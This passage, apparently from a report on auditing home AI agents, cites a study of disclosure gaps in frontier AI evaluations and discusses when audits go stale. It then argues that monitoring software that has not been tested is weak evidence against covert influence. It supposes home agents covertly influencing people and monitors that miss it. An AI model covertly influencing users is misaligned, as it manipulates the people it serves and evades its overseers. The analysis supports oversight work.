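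Published AI evaluations often omit this kind of information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed details of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These scores measure only disclosure, so some of the evaluations may still have been sound.

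Staufer and colleagues also want reports to list what would make them out of date. For a home agent, the list should include a new model, a new kind of device or a new commercial partner. Jenkins and colleagues consider one-time certification insufficient because agents can change after an audit.

A lack of alerts from an operator's monitoring software should count for very little in a clean report until someone tests such software on covert influence. With the error rates assumed earlier, only about 1 in 20,000 homes without an alert would be affected. But that figure depends on the screen catching 95% of affected homes, and none of the home-monitoring detectors described earlier has had such a test.
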